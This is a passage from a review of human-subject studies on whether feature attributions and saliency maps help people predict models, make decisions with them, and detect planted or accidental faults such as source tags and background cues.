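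Changing the chart made little difference. Participants did about equally well with ordinary bars and with a waterfall plot, which lines up the bars to show how they add up to the prediction. They did worse with a force plot, which packs the contributions into one horizontal band, but mainly when they saw it first. Redesigning the waterfall and force plots did not notably improve results. People who reported more knowledge of AI found the charts slightly more informative but answered slightly fewer questions correctly.

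### The first controlled tests with people

Hase and Bansal's 2020 experiment was the first to compare people who saw examples with explanations to a baseline in which they saw the same examples without them. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The models classified film review excerpts as positive or negative, or predicted from a table whether a person earned more than $50,000.

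In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the true label and the model's prediction, then predicted the model's output for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the model's output for altered inputs, first without and then with explanations of the originals. The study included LIME and four other kinds of explanation. Anchor gives a rule that almost guarantees the prediction, such as the presence of certain words. The prototype method uses a different network, which classifies an input by its similarity to stored examples and shows the closest one. The decision boundary method shows a series of edits that would change the prediction. The composite method combines LIME with these three.

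| Explanation | Text | Tabular | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

The figures are changes in accuracy in percentage points. The first two columns combine both tests, and the last two combine both kinds of data. Only LIME's gain on tabular data and the prototype method's gain in counterfactual simulation were statistically significant. With 20 comparisons, chance alone would produce about one significant result on average. The study had 39 completed or partly completed tests across ten combinations of method and data, so each figure depends on only a few people. Students' ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped, and the composite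 was among the best rated.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, pointed out a flaw in this design. Everybody did the test without explanations first, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. In their own experiments, 1,150 people recruited through Mechanical Turk each took part in only one condition. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new images. While studying, one group saw no maps, and six saw saliency maps from different methods. As a control, another group saw maps of whatever stood out in each image, computed without using the model. Nobody saw maps for the new images.

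Colin and colleagues used three tasks. The first repeated Ribeiro and colleagues' wolf and husky task, with a classifier that relied on the background. The second used leaves from two plant families that people can't tell apart by shape. The third used photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, which the network often confused. In both animal tasks, the network got half of the pictures wrong. The table gives each group's accuracy averaged over the three rounds.

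| Maps shown while studying | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Control | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Gradient | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| Gradient × input | 65.7% | 79.6% | 56.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 71.1% | 83.4% | 58.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Occlusion | 74.9% | 82.6% | 55.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over several noisy copies of the image, and occlusion applies the removal method to parts of an image. On the husky task, people did better with Grad-CAM, occlusion or SmoothGrad than with no map, and Grad-CAM's gain was large, at 21 points. On the leaf task, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients helped. No method helped on the fox task. The control map never helped by more than a point or two, so the gains can't come just from giving people something extra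 to look at.

The best method depended on the task. Across the three tasks, faithfulness, as measured by deletion, had a weak and possibly negative relation to usefulness. The complexity of the maps didn't explain the failure on the foxes either. Colin and colleagues suggest that a saliency map shows which parts of an image the network used, but not which features of those parts. Highlighting the background around a wolf makes the rule obvious because people can see the snow, but highlighting a fox's ears doesn't show whether the network used their length, shape or colour.

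To test this idea, Colin and colleagues automatically measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes look. Maps helped less where the regions looked more alike, and the foxes had high similarity for every method. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on only three tasks, which differed in many other ways. An experiment that varied only the similarity of the classes would test it better.

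### Practitioners choosing between models

Developers might get more from a saliency map than crowdworkers do. Im and colleagues gave 43 people with some machine learning experience two tasks that resemble a developer's work. In model selection, participants compared two networks that were supposed to detect trains and buses, and said which was more likely to be right about a given picture. One network had learned from mislabelled data and detected cars, vans and trucks instead. In counterfactual simulation, participants said whether blurring a large rectangle of the picture would change a network's prediction.

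Some participants worked without saliency maps. The others saw one of three kinds, either only while studying examples or during the test as well. Two kinds came from existing methods, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM. The third was an "oracle" that Im and colleagues designed to reveal the right answer through simple patterns of highlighting. It was meant to show the most a saliency map could achieve.

| Maps | Model selection | Counterfactual simulation |
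|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad, studying only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| Grad-CAM, studying only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Oracle, studying only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| SmoothGrad, studying and test | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM, studying and test | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle, studying and test | 75.6% | 68.1% |

None of the differences from the group without maps was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But with about six people per group, the 95% intervals extend roughly ten points either side of each average, so the study could have missed a considerable gain. On model selection, the oracle's highlighting always revealed the answer, yet people who saw it during the test still got about a quarter of the questions wrong, presumably because they didn't always notice that it did.

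Im and colleagues also asked participants to describe the models. On the first task, 41.7% of those with the oracle mentioned that one network made mistakes on cars, compared with 16.7% of those without maps and 12.5% of those with real maps. On the second task, the simplest rule was that blurring never turned a "no train or bus" into a detection. Five of the six people without maps described this rule, but only 12.5% of those with real maps did. One participant with Grad-CAM thought the network looked for streaks of similar colour. These results suggest that a map can distract people from a pattern they would have found in the predictions alone, though the samples are again tiny.

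### Adding up the bars

Accuracy doesn't show how people arrive at their predictions. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 20 undergraduates to think aloud while predicting a model's output from tables with five features, such as the acidity and alcohol content of a wine. Some saw signed attributions, with bars pointing towards one class or the other, and others saw only the size of the contributions that supported the prediction.

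Everyone with signed attributions ended up comparing the total length of the bars on each side, though many looked only at the longest bars unless the result was close. People with unsigned bars varied more in their strategies. Some recalled earlier cases in which the most important features had similar values. Others remembered which way each feature usually pointed and added up the bars accordingly. A few ignored the feature values and looked for patterns in the bars alone, such as one feature being more important than another, which is a mistake because a feature's importance depends on its value. Some gave up on the explanation and went back to guessing from the features.

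Adding up signed bars exploits the leak, because it produces the right output without requiring any knowledge of how the model treats acidity or alcohol. A larger experiment by Bin Rawshan and colleagues, with 335 participants, separates the effect of the leak from learning by testing people who trained with explanations both with and without them. With signed attributions on the screen, these people predicted the model's output significantly better than those who had never seen an explanation. They still did better than that group when the attributions were removed, which is better evidence of understanding because they could no longer read off the answer.

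Bin Rawshan and colleagues then fitted computer models of each strategy to people's answers to infer who had used which. Depending on the dataset, between 32% and 65% of people trained with attributions still seemed to estimate each feature's contribution and add up the results when the attributions were no longer on the screen. The others relied on a few features that seemed to matter generally, as people without explanations did. Those who kept adding up contributions were more accurate. Random guessing best fitted the answers of about 14% of participants. These inferences depend on which strategies the researchers included. People using a strategy that was missing from the interviews would have been assigned to the listed strategy most like theirs.

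### How correct a highlight has to be

Studies that compare attribution methods can't isolate the effect of faithfulness, because the maps also differ in sharpness, complexity and appearance. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, varied only how correct the highlights were. They could do this because they used no real model. They generated curves of 200 time points by adding a random walk to a peak or valley 30 points long, and told participants that an AI sorted the curves into class A if they contained the peak and class B if they contained the valley. The random walk had peaks and valleys of its own, so people needed the highlight to know which one determined the class.

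A fully correct highlight covered the 30 points that determined the class. For the other groups, the researchers shifted it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with those points. The highlight stayed on the screen during the test, but its position was unrelated to the class, so participants still had to look at the curve underneath. Two hundred people with at least a bachelor's degree did 20 training trials, in which they learned the AI's answer after each prediction, and then 20 test trials without feedback. Afterwards they described the pattern they thought the AI used.

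| Correctness of the highlight | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Named the true rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.690 | 0.237 | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 0.625 | 0.179 | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 0.544 | 0.131 | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 0.525 | 0.125 | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. Baer and colleagues had decided beforehand that a difference of 0.10, or two more mistakes in 20, would be large enough to matter. Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% correctness than at 100%. They found no drop in accuracy from 70% to 55%, and could rule out one of 0.10 or more. They interpret this as a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70% correctness, below which further errors make no difference.

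The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. The estimated loss was 0.066, with a 95% interval from a loss of 0.148 to a gain of 0.017. The true effect could therefore be zero, or larger than the difference Baer and colleagues considered important. This uncertainty matters because differences of this size may be typical of the attribution methods that researchers compare.

The evidence for a threshold is also weaker than it seems. The estimated losses from 100% to 85% and from 85% to 70% are similar, at 0.066 and 0.081, as one would expect from a steady decline. By 70%, the average was within 0.05 of guessing and had almost no room to fall further, so a steady decline would look much the same as a threshold. Researchers could distinguish the two with an easier task, on which people do fairly well even with poor highlights.

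Some participants learned to predict the AI and others didn't, which the averages don't show. With fully correct highlights, 23 of 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 test trials right, while many of the others stayed near chance. When the highlights were 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 15 right. Less correct highlights reduced the number of people who learned to predict the AI, rather than making everyone slightly worse. A highlight that was 70% correct still covered 21 of the 30 important points, which would probably have been enough for someone who already knew the rule. The difficulty was discovering the rule from 20 examples in which part of the highlight was in the wrong place.

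Most participants did not work out what the AI was doing, even with a perfect highlight. Of the 51 who saw one, only 14 described localised peaks and valleys, while 31 named something else, such as the overall trend. Of the 23 who predicted well, 12 gave the right rule, 9 gave a wrong one and 2 said they had found no pattern. Some of those who didn't give the right rule may have learned to recognise the right shapes without being able to describe them, since abstract curves are hard to put into words. Across all four groups, 23 people described only the highlighting, not the curve, so they may have misunderstood what a highlight is for. This fits the suggestion by Colin and colleagues that people can know which part of an input a model used without knowing what the model detected there.

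The experiment had no group without highlights, so it can't measure the gain defined at the start. It also can't show whether a 70% correct highlight misleads people or merely fails to help. It tested only one simple rule, and every error was a sideways shift. Errors in real attributions are messier and might be easier or harder to disregard.

Participants' own ratings hardly reflected these differences. In the group with fully correct highlights, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, but so did 40% of the group with 70% correct highlights and 37% of the group with 55%, most of whom were close to guessing. Ratings correlated with accuracy only when the highlights were fully correct, at 0.28 to 0.43 depending on the question. At 85% correct, where some people still predicted well, most of the correlations were near zero. Users of a real attribution method rarely know how correct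 its output is, so they can't tell whether to trust their sense of understanding.

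## Whether attributions improve decisions made with a model

A doctor who uses a diagnostic model doesn't have to predict its output, because the diagnosis is already on her screen. She has to decide whether to accept it. An attribution is useful to her if it helps her reach the right diagnosis more often, or just as often with less work. To measure accuracy, researchers give people tasks with known answers and, ideally, compare four figures:

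- the accuracy of people working alone
- the accuracy of the model alone
- the accuracy of people who see the model's prediction
- the accuracy of people who see the prediction and an explanation.

To measure the effect of the explanations, subtract the accuracy of people who see only the model's predictions from the accuracy of people who see both predictions and explanations. Both groups see the same predictions, so only the explanations differ. A comparison with people working without the model would also include the effect of the predictions. Suppose a doctor is right in 70% of cases alone and the model is right in 90%. She is right in 85% when she sees the model's predictions and 87% when she also sees attributions. She does 17 points better than she did alone, but the attributions account for only 2 of those points. She would have been right in 90% of cases if she had always followed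 the model.

Many researchers aim for complementary performance, in which people using the model are more accurate than either people or the model alone. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls it "the holy grail". The doctor in the example falls short of it, even though the attributions helped her. People and a model can also achieve complementary performance when the explanation adds nothing.

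The same experiment can be cited as a success or a failure, depending on the comparison. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) cites work by Lai and Tan on fake reviews as evidence that highlighting words helps people decide. Fok and Weld accept that the explanations improved people's accuracy, but list the same work as a failure because people still did worse than the model.

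### Following the model when it is wrong

An explanation can raise accuracy just by making people more willing to follow the model. If the model is right in a share a of cases, the effect of the explanation is

effect = a × (change when the model is right) + (1 − a) × (change when the model is wrong).

Overreliance is following the model when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting its output when it is right. An explanation that makes people more likely to follow the model, whether or not it is right, reduces underreliance but increases overreliance. If the model is usually right, people's average accuracy goes up even though they are no better at telling good predictions from bad ones.

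*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured the two changes separately. (The figures here come from the preprint; *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.) In the first of two experiments, 623 members of the public judged whether each of 12 skin photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The model misclassified two of the photographs. One group saw the model's prediction and confidence. The other groups saw a Grad-CAM saliency map, similar photographs with the same label as the prediction, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, an early language model that could process images.

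| Help from the model | Change when it was right | Change when it was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Grad-CAM | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The figures are changes in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with decisions made without the model. Each explanation that raised accuracy more when the model was right also lowered it more when the model was wrong. Grad-CAM hardly changed either figure. Its overall advantage over the prediction and confidence alone was 0.7 points, and none of the overall differences between explanations was statistically significant. When the model was wrong, the written explanations lowered accuracy significantly more than the prediction alone did.

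The written explanations did better overall because the model was right five times as often as it was wrong. If the effects stayed the same with a less accurate model, they would lose their advantage over the prediction alone once the model's accuracy fell below about 58%. Dermatologists also rated the quality of each explanation. When the model was right, even low-quality written explanations helped people more than low-quality Grad-CAM maps.

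No one's average accuracy was close to the model's. Across all groups, people were right 69.7% of the time without the model and 75.8% with it, while the model was right 83.3% of the time.

In the second experiment, 153 primary care doctors did a harder task, typing up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs of skin conditions. Their first diagnosis was right in 11.5% of cases without the model, and the model's help raised this by 21.5 percentage points. The prediction alone gave the largest improvement, about 26 points, and the written explanations gave the smallest, about 18, though this difference could easily be due to chance. Doctors who saw Grad-CAM maps or written explanations became significantly more confident, while those who saw only the prediction did not.

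Wrong predictions hardly affected the doctors' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise made the doctors resilient. But the doctors gave so few correct diagnoses alone that wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much. Xu and colleagues tried to rule out task difficulty as an explanation by giving the same task to 320 medical students. A larger share of the students were "deferential", meaning they were right only when the model was right. This definition also includes people who ignored the model's mistakes but didn't know the answer themselves, so it can't distinguish deference from lack of knowledge.

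The doctors may have trusted the model too little. Even with its help, their first diagnosis was right in about 33% of cases and one of their three diagnoses was right in about 60%, while the model was right in about 79%. Many doctors presumably added its suggestion to their list without putting it first. Such caution protects patients if the model is poor, but here it caused more errors than it prevented.

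Fok and Weld argue for this reason that counting how often people follow a model's mistakes is a bad way to judge their reliance on it. If a person who is right 60% of the time is unsure and follows a model that is right 99.999% of the time, she has made a sensible choice, even if the model turns out to be wrong. Or suppose a model gives the same advice on two identical loan applications, and one borrower repays while the other defaults. The advice was right in only one case, but the lender had no way to tell which. Fok and Weld prefer to ask whether people follow the model when they should expect it to do better than they would. This standard is fairer to the decision maker, but it requires an estimate of how accurate the person and the model each are on the kind of case in question.

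### Explanations with no information in them

A bar chart or heatmap may change people's decisions regardless of what it shows. It might make them look at the input more carefully, or trust the model because it seems sophisticated. A placebo explanation looks like an explanation but carries no information about the model. Comparing the decisions people make with real explanations to those they make with placebos shows whether the explanations' content matters.

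In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) included a placebo in an experiment with 796 people recruited through Mechanical Turk. In each of ten trials, participants saw explanations of two models that predicted Airbnb listing prices and chose the one they thought would be more accurate. One model was trained on listings in New York and the other on listings in Los Angeles. Dinu and colleagues tested both on New York listings, so the New York model was the right choice. Participants were therefore deciding which model to rely on, a step before deciding whether to accept a single prediction.

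Some participants saw SHAP values, others saw the feature weights of a linear model (ridge or lasso regression), and the placebo group saw random numbers in the same kind of bar chart. Some of the explanations were for models with 19 numeric features, and the rest were for models with eight more features, most of them categorical.

| Explanation | 19 features | 27 features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
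| Random numbers | 49.5% | 60.2% | 54.8% |
| Ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% | 50.9% |
| Lasso regression | 54.1% | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% | 61.6% |

With 27 features, the placebo group, who saw random numbers, chose the right model 60.2% of the time. Dinu and colleagues suspect that these people chose whichever model had the smaller error for the listing on the screen, although the instructions warned against it. That strategy would have been right in six of the ten trials with 27 features and five of the ten with 19, close to the placebo group's actual results.

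Compared with the placebo, SHAP looks less helpful and ridge regression looks harmful. SHAP's 69.5% is 19.5 points above chance but only 9.3 points above what people scored with random numbers. With ridge regression, people scored 46.7%, which is close to chance but 13.5 points lower than with random numbers. Perhaps the real weights led people to abandon a simple strategy that worked fairly well.

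Dinu and colleagues conclude that attributions were of marginal use and sometimes made decisions worse. With 19 features, none of the explanations did more than six points better than the placebo. SHAP's nine-point lead with 27 features is more encouraging than their conclusion suggests. If the groups were of equal size, each had about 100 people who answered ten questions, so the lead is probably not due to chance. It may not appear with other data, though, because accuracy varied a great deal with the particular listings people saw, and they used only ten. They found no evidence that the number of features in the chart, from 1 to 19, made any difference.

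### Heatmaps of birds and dogs

Nguyen and colleagues tested heatmaps on a decision about single predictions. They showed 320 laypeople photographs with a label from an image classifier and asked whether the label was right. Everyone saw the classifier's confidence, a short definition of the label and three typical photographs of the class. Some people saw nothing else. Others also saw one of the following:

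- a Grad-CAM heatmap
- a heatmap from extremal perturbation, a method that searches for the small regions of an image that best preserve the class score
- a heatmap from a program that finds the most conspicuous object in a picture and makes no use of the classifier
- the three training images of the predicted class that were most similar to the photograph, as measured inside the network.

The third kind of heatmap is a placebo for the first two, because it can show where an object is but not what the classifier used. Half the participants judged labels from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of mostly familiar things, and the other half judged labels for 120 dog breeds.

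| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Conspicuous object (placebo) | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Nearest training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people did about equally well with the three kinds of heatmap, and significantly better with the nearest training images than with Grad-CAM or the placebo. On dogs, people who saw extremal perturbation heatmaps were five points less accurate than people who saw no explanation, and the nearest images lowered accuracy almost as much. Both drops were significant, but the one-point drop with Grad-CAM was not.

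These averages come from an unusual mix of photographs. The classifier was right about only a third of them and made ordinary mistakes on another third. The rest were adversarial images, which the researchers had altered slightly to make the classifier fail. Someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, better than any of the groups who judged dogs. The mix therefore lowers the score of any explanation that makes people accept more labels. People who saw explanations tended to accept more, except in the placebo group, who rejected more.

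Nguyen and colleagues also estimated how accurate people would be on the original datasets, which contain no adversarial images and where the model's labels are correct far more often. They compared these estimates with a rule that accepts the model's label whenever its confidence is above a threshold. On dogs, the rule was right 81.1% of the time. People who saw only the confidence or a heatmap did worse, with one group as low as 76.5%. People who saw the nearest training images did best, at 82.9%, although they had been among the worst on the mixed photographs. An explanation that encourages people to accept the model's label would produce this reversal, because accepting is more often the right decision on the original datasets.

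On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the model alone was right 80.8% of the time, and people who saw its confidence were right 84.8% of the time. People who saw heatmaps did another two to four points better, but the placebo heatmap produced a similar gain, so the improvement isn't good evidence that attributions helped. Pointing out the main object may help people inspect a photograph, and a heatmap can do that without explaining the classifier.

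Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether automatic scores could have predicted which heatmaps would help. They correlated the pointing game, the overlap score and a related measure with people's accuracy on the same images. The correlations were 0.15 to 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and between −0.12 and 0.07 in all other cases. People often made the right decision even when the heatmap missed the object almost completely.

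Some weakness in these correlations is expected, because as few as two people saw each combination of image and heatmap. That makes the accuracy figure for a single image very noisy, and noise pushes a correlation towards zero. The analysis also included only images that the classifier had labelled correctly, so it can't show whether a high-scoring heatmap helps people catch mistakes. All three scores measure plausibility, so the results don't show whether faithfulness scores would do better, although Colin and colleagues found that deletion also predicted usefulness poorly in their experiments.

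Nguyen and colleagues repeated the ImageNet task with 11 machine learning researchers. The six who saw nearest images were right 76.7% of the time, and the five who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps were right 68.0% of the time. Because the study had so few people and no group without explanations, it is weak evidence on whether Grad-CAM helped or hurt them.

### Checking an answer without solving the task

Fok and Weld argue that explanations help with some decisions and not others because an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets people verify the model's answer. Checking the answer with the explanation has to take less effort than working out the answer oneself.

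Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. A model predicts whether there is a way through, and the explanation is a highlighted path. A person who sees the path can check whether it crosses a wall, and if it doesn't, the model is right. Without the path, she can trust the model, ignore it or solve the maze herself. Vasconcelos and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind, and according to Fok and Weld, people shown the path did better than either people or the model alone.

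In the ideal case, the explanation lets people recognise every correct answer, and they solve the remaining cases themselves. If the model is right in a share a of cases and people are right in a share h of the cases they solve alone, their accuracy together is

a + (1 − a) × h.

Even a very poor model can improve decisions if its correct answers are easy to recognise. Fok and Weld imagine a model that is right 10% of the time on a task with 1,000 possible answers. With its help, someone who is right 80% of the time alone would reach 82%, and someone who is right 50% of the time would reach 55%.

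An explanation doesn't have to prove the answer to be useful. Fok and Weld suggest that drawing 90% of the path through a maze would still save enough effort to help. They also suggest that a complete path would not help if the maze had three exits and the question was which one is closest. A path to the exit the model recommends doesn't show that the other two are further away, so the person would still have to find those paths herself. Drawing the shortest path to each exit would solve the problem. Fok and Weld present these testable predictions as conjectures.

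On this account, the form of an explanation doesn't determine whether it is useful. Fok and Weld compare two examples of highlighting. In the first, a model answers a question about where Albert Einstein was born and highlights the encyclopaedia sentence that says he was born in Ulm. Anyone who trusts the encyclopaedia can check the answer by reading that sentence. In the second, a model classifies a film review as positive and highlights its opening praise for the special effects. The highlight may faithfully show why the model classified the review as positive, but the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. A reader can discover this only by reading the rest of the review, which the model was supposed to make unnecessary.

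Most attributions, like the second highlight, show which features moved the prediction but not whether the prediction is right. When a model makes a mistake for a sensible-looking reason, the attribution can make people more confident in the wrong answer. A model can also be right for a bad reason. Someone who notices the bad reason may wrongly reject the answer, and even if she doesn't, she still has to solve the task from the beginning.

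For some decisions, no explanation could let people check the model's answer. Whether a defendant will reoffend or a borrower will default depends partly on events that haven't happened yet. An attribution for a credit model can list income and missed payments, but the lender can't use that list to verify the forecast.

Fok and Weld also conclude that faithfulness is largely irrelevant to a single decision. A valid path through a maze proves that there is a way through, even if the model reached its answer by some other means. A list of a large model's weights would be perfectly faithful but wouldn't help someone make a single decision. However, Fok and Weld acknowledge that faithful explanations may help people learn a model's strengths and weaknesses over time.

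### How well the account fits the evidence

Fok and Weld collected 29 comparisons from studies published by 2023 and judged whether each explanation let people verify the model's answer. By their count, five did, and all five produced complementary performance, meaning that people using the model did better than either people or the model alone. None of the other 24 comparisons gave clear evidence that an explanation had produced this benefit.

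Twenty of the 29 used feature importance or attribution maps. They included experiments on income, recidivism, apartment prices and sepsis treatment, and a fraud detection study by Jesus and colleagues. In 19 of the 20, people with explanations did no better than the better of people alone and the model alone. The exception was an experiment in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2020), in which people judged the sentiment of reviews with the words important to the model highlighted. People and the model together did better than either alone, but they did equally well when people saw only the prediction and the model's confidence. Nguyen and colleagues report that, in this work, explanations made people more likely to accept the model's answer whether or not it was correct.

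The five successes included the mazes and a trivia game studied by Feng and Boyd-Graber. Fok and Weld describe the game's explanations as rationales, but Nguyen and colleagues say that an attribution method highlighted the words. If Nguyen and colleagues are right, the game is an example of attributions improving decisions where, on this account, they should, because a highlighted clue can be enough to confirm an answer.

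The agreement between theory and results is weaker evidence than the count suggests, because Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known and had no independent measure of how hard it was to check an answer. Some of their classifications are debatable. For example, they say that nearest training images didn't let people verify the model's answers in an image classification study by Taesiri and colleagues, though comparing a photograph with examples of the predicted class seems a natural way to check a label.

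The work on fake reviews shows that complementary performance is also the wrong outcome for judging an explanation's own effect. Fok and Weld reply that the model in such studies was much better than the people, so the explanations may just have persuaded people to follow it. Their suspicion is reasonable, and separate results for cases where the model was right and cases where it was wrong, like those of Xu and colleagues, would show whether it is true.

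The account explains several details of the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues. When the classifier mistook a bee-eater for a lorikeet, the nearest training images showed lorikeets with a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the photograph lacked. A layperson could see the difference and reject the label. The heatmaps usually highlighted the main object whether the label was right or wrong, so people couldn't use them to check the label. With adversarial photographs of dogs, the nearest images often showed a breed almost identical to the true one. Laypeople couldn't tell the breeds apart, and the images made them more likely to accept the classifier's mistake.

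Checking an answer therefore takes knowledge as well as a suitable explanation. Fok and Weld found the same condition in the psychology of group decisions, where one member can convince the others of a correct solution only if they know enough to recognise that it is correct. In MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu gives a similar explanation for the difference between doctors and the public. He says doctors already have a diagnosis in mind and compare the model's reasons with their training, whereas laypeople may use those reasons to form their opinion.

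But doctors gained less on average from an explanation than from the prediction alone, when they should have gained more if explanations made checking easier. This may be because they worked from photographs. Doctors normally also use an examination and the patient's history to diagnose a rash, and an accurate description of how it looks may fit several diseases. If so, the doctors couldn't check the answer, and the result is compatible with the account. Since the account can explain either result, testing it requires measuring checkability before the experiment.

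Two other findings fall outside Fok and Weld's claim. SHAP values helped people choose the better Airbnb model when there were 27 features, though people couldn't have used the values to verify a price prediction. This doesn't contradict Fok and Weld, who limit their claim to decisions about individual cases, but it shows that an attribution can inform a decision about a model without making any single answer easier to check. Placebo heatmaps also helped people judge a classifier's labels on ordinary ImageNet photographs, even though the maps contained nothing about the classifier's reasons, perhaps because people looked harder at the object or were more willing to call a label wrong.

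The effort needed to check a model's prediction also affects how long a decision takes. Fok and Weld count it as an improvement when decisions take less time or effort, so an explanation could succeed by saving time even if accuracy stays the same. A study that reports only accuracy would show no effect in that case. Attributions can also slow decisions down, because they take time to read even when people can't use them for checking.

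Attributions that can't confirm a model's answer can still improve a decision in one clear way, by showing that the answer rests on irrelevant evidence. Fok and Weld describe a model that diagnoses lung cancer from a scan and highlights a mark outside the lung. The radiologist still has to read the scan herself, but she has a good reason to disregard the model's diagnosis. Fok and Weld think such cases are rare, because a model's mistakes seldom come with reasons that look so obviously wrong.

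## Whether attributions help people find faults in a model

A developer can test an attribution and act on the result, which a doctor or a loan applicant usually can't do. If a heatmap suggests that a classifier relies on a watermark, the developer can erase the watermark, run the classifier again and see whether the prediction changes. If it does, she can fix the training data. *Measure Utility, Gain Trust* (2020) similarly describes debugging as a search for flaws in the model or its data that developers can correct before anyone uses the model.

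An attribution doesn't have to be right every time to help people find faults. Suppose a team inspects heatmaps for 100 classifiers, 10 of which have a fault, and comes to suspect 8 of the faulty ones and 27 of the sound ones. Fewer than one in four of these suspicions is correct, so the heatmaps would be useless to somebody who had to act on them alone. But the team can find 8 faults by running only 35 quick experiments. The two missed faults are more serious than the 27 false alarms, because the team won't run experiments on classifiers it doesn't suspect.

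### The source tag on the horses

The imagined horse classifier in the section on plausibility, which had a watermark to rely on, has a real counterpart. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a deep neural network with an older kind of classifier, based on Fisher vectors, on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses accurately. Heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation showed that the network relied on the horse and its rider, while the older classifier relied mostly on the lower left corner of the picture. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag there, which nobody had noticed before.

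Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the suspicion with experiments. When they cut the tag out of horse pictures, the older classifier's score for "horse" fell considerably, while the network's hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older classifier's output changed from "car" to "horse". Nobody had planted the source tag, so this was a discovery, unlike the snow fault that Ribeiro and colleagues had built into their wolf and husky classifier on purpose.

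That result doesn't show how many faults people miss when they inspect heatmaps by eye. In the same paper, Lapuschkin and colleagues inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing that, for aeroplanes, the deep network was using the padding, a border added to make each picture square. The border was mostly plain blue around aeroplanes, and changing it had a strong effect on the network's output. They found this fault with a program they wrote because examining heatmaps one by one is slow. It groups similar heatmaps within a class, so that a person can look at a few groups instead of thousands of pictures.

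The study also had no group that searched for faults without heatmaps. Someone who browsed a few dozen horse pictures might have spotted the tag too.

### How to plant a fault

To count missed faults, researchers plant the faults themselves, as in the faithfulness test with telltale words. They also need a sound model to count false alarms, so a full test has five steps:

1. Choose a cue that has no real connection to the task, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray.
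2. Add the cue to the training images of one class and train a model on them. Train a second model on clean images.
3. Check that the first model relies on the cue and the second doesn't.
4. Show attributions for both models to people, or feed them to a program, without revealing which model is which.
5. Count how often the faulty model arouses suspicion (detections) and how often the sound one does (false alarms).

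The third step doesn't need an attribution. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, take inputs that the model does not assign to class j, add the cue, and measure how many the model then assigns to j:

reliance = P(f(x with the cue) = j | f(x) ≠ j).

They called a model faulty if this exceeded 0.85 for a cue, and sound if it stayed below 0.1 for every cue and class. A developer who already suspects the hospital tag can run the same test. An attribution might save her some work if the cue is hard to add or remove, but otherwise the direct test is better evidence. Attributions could help more by leading her to suspect the tag in the first place.

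Confirming a fault and discovering one are different tasks. A developer who wants to confirm a fault already knows which cue she suspects the model of using, and she examines attributions for inputs that contain it. To discover a fault, she has to notice something she wasn't looking for, perhaps without any inputs that contain the cue.

### Quality testers with heatmaps

An earlier paper, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), used the background as the planted cue. Every bird in the training data appeared against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The trained network classified 97% of empty skies and forests as if they contained the matching animal. All 15 attribution methods tested put weight on the background, though two matched an ideal map of the background very poorly.

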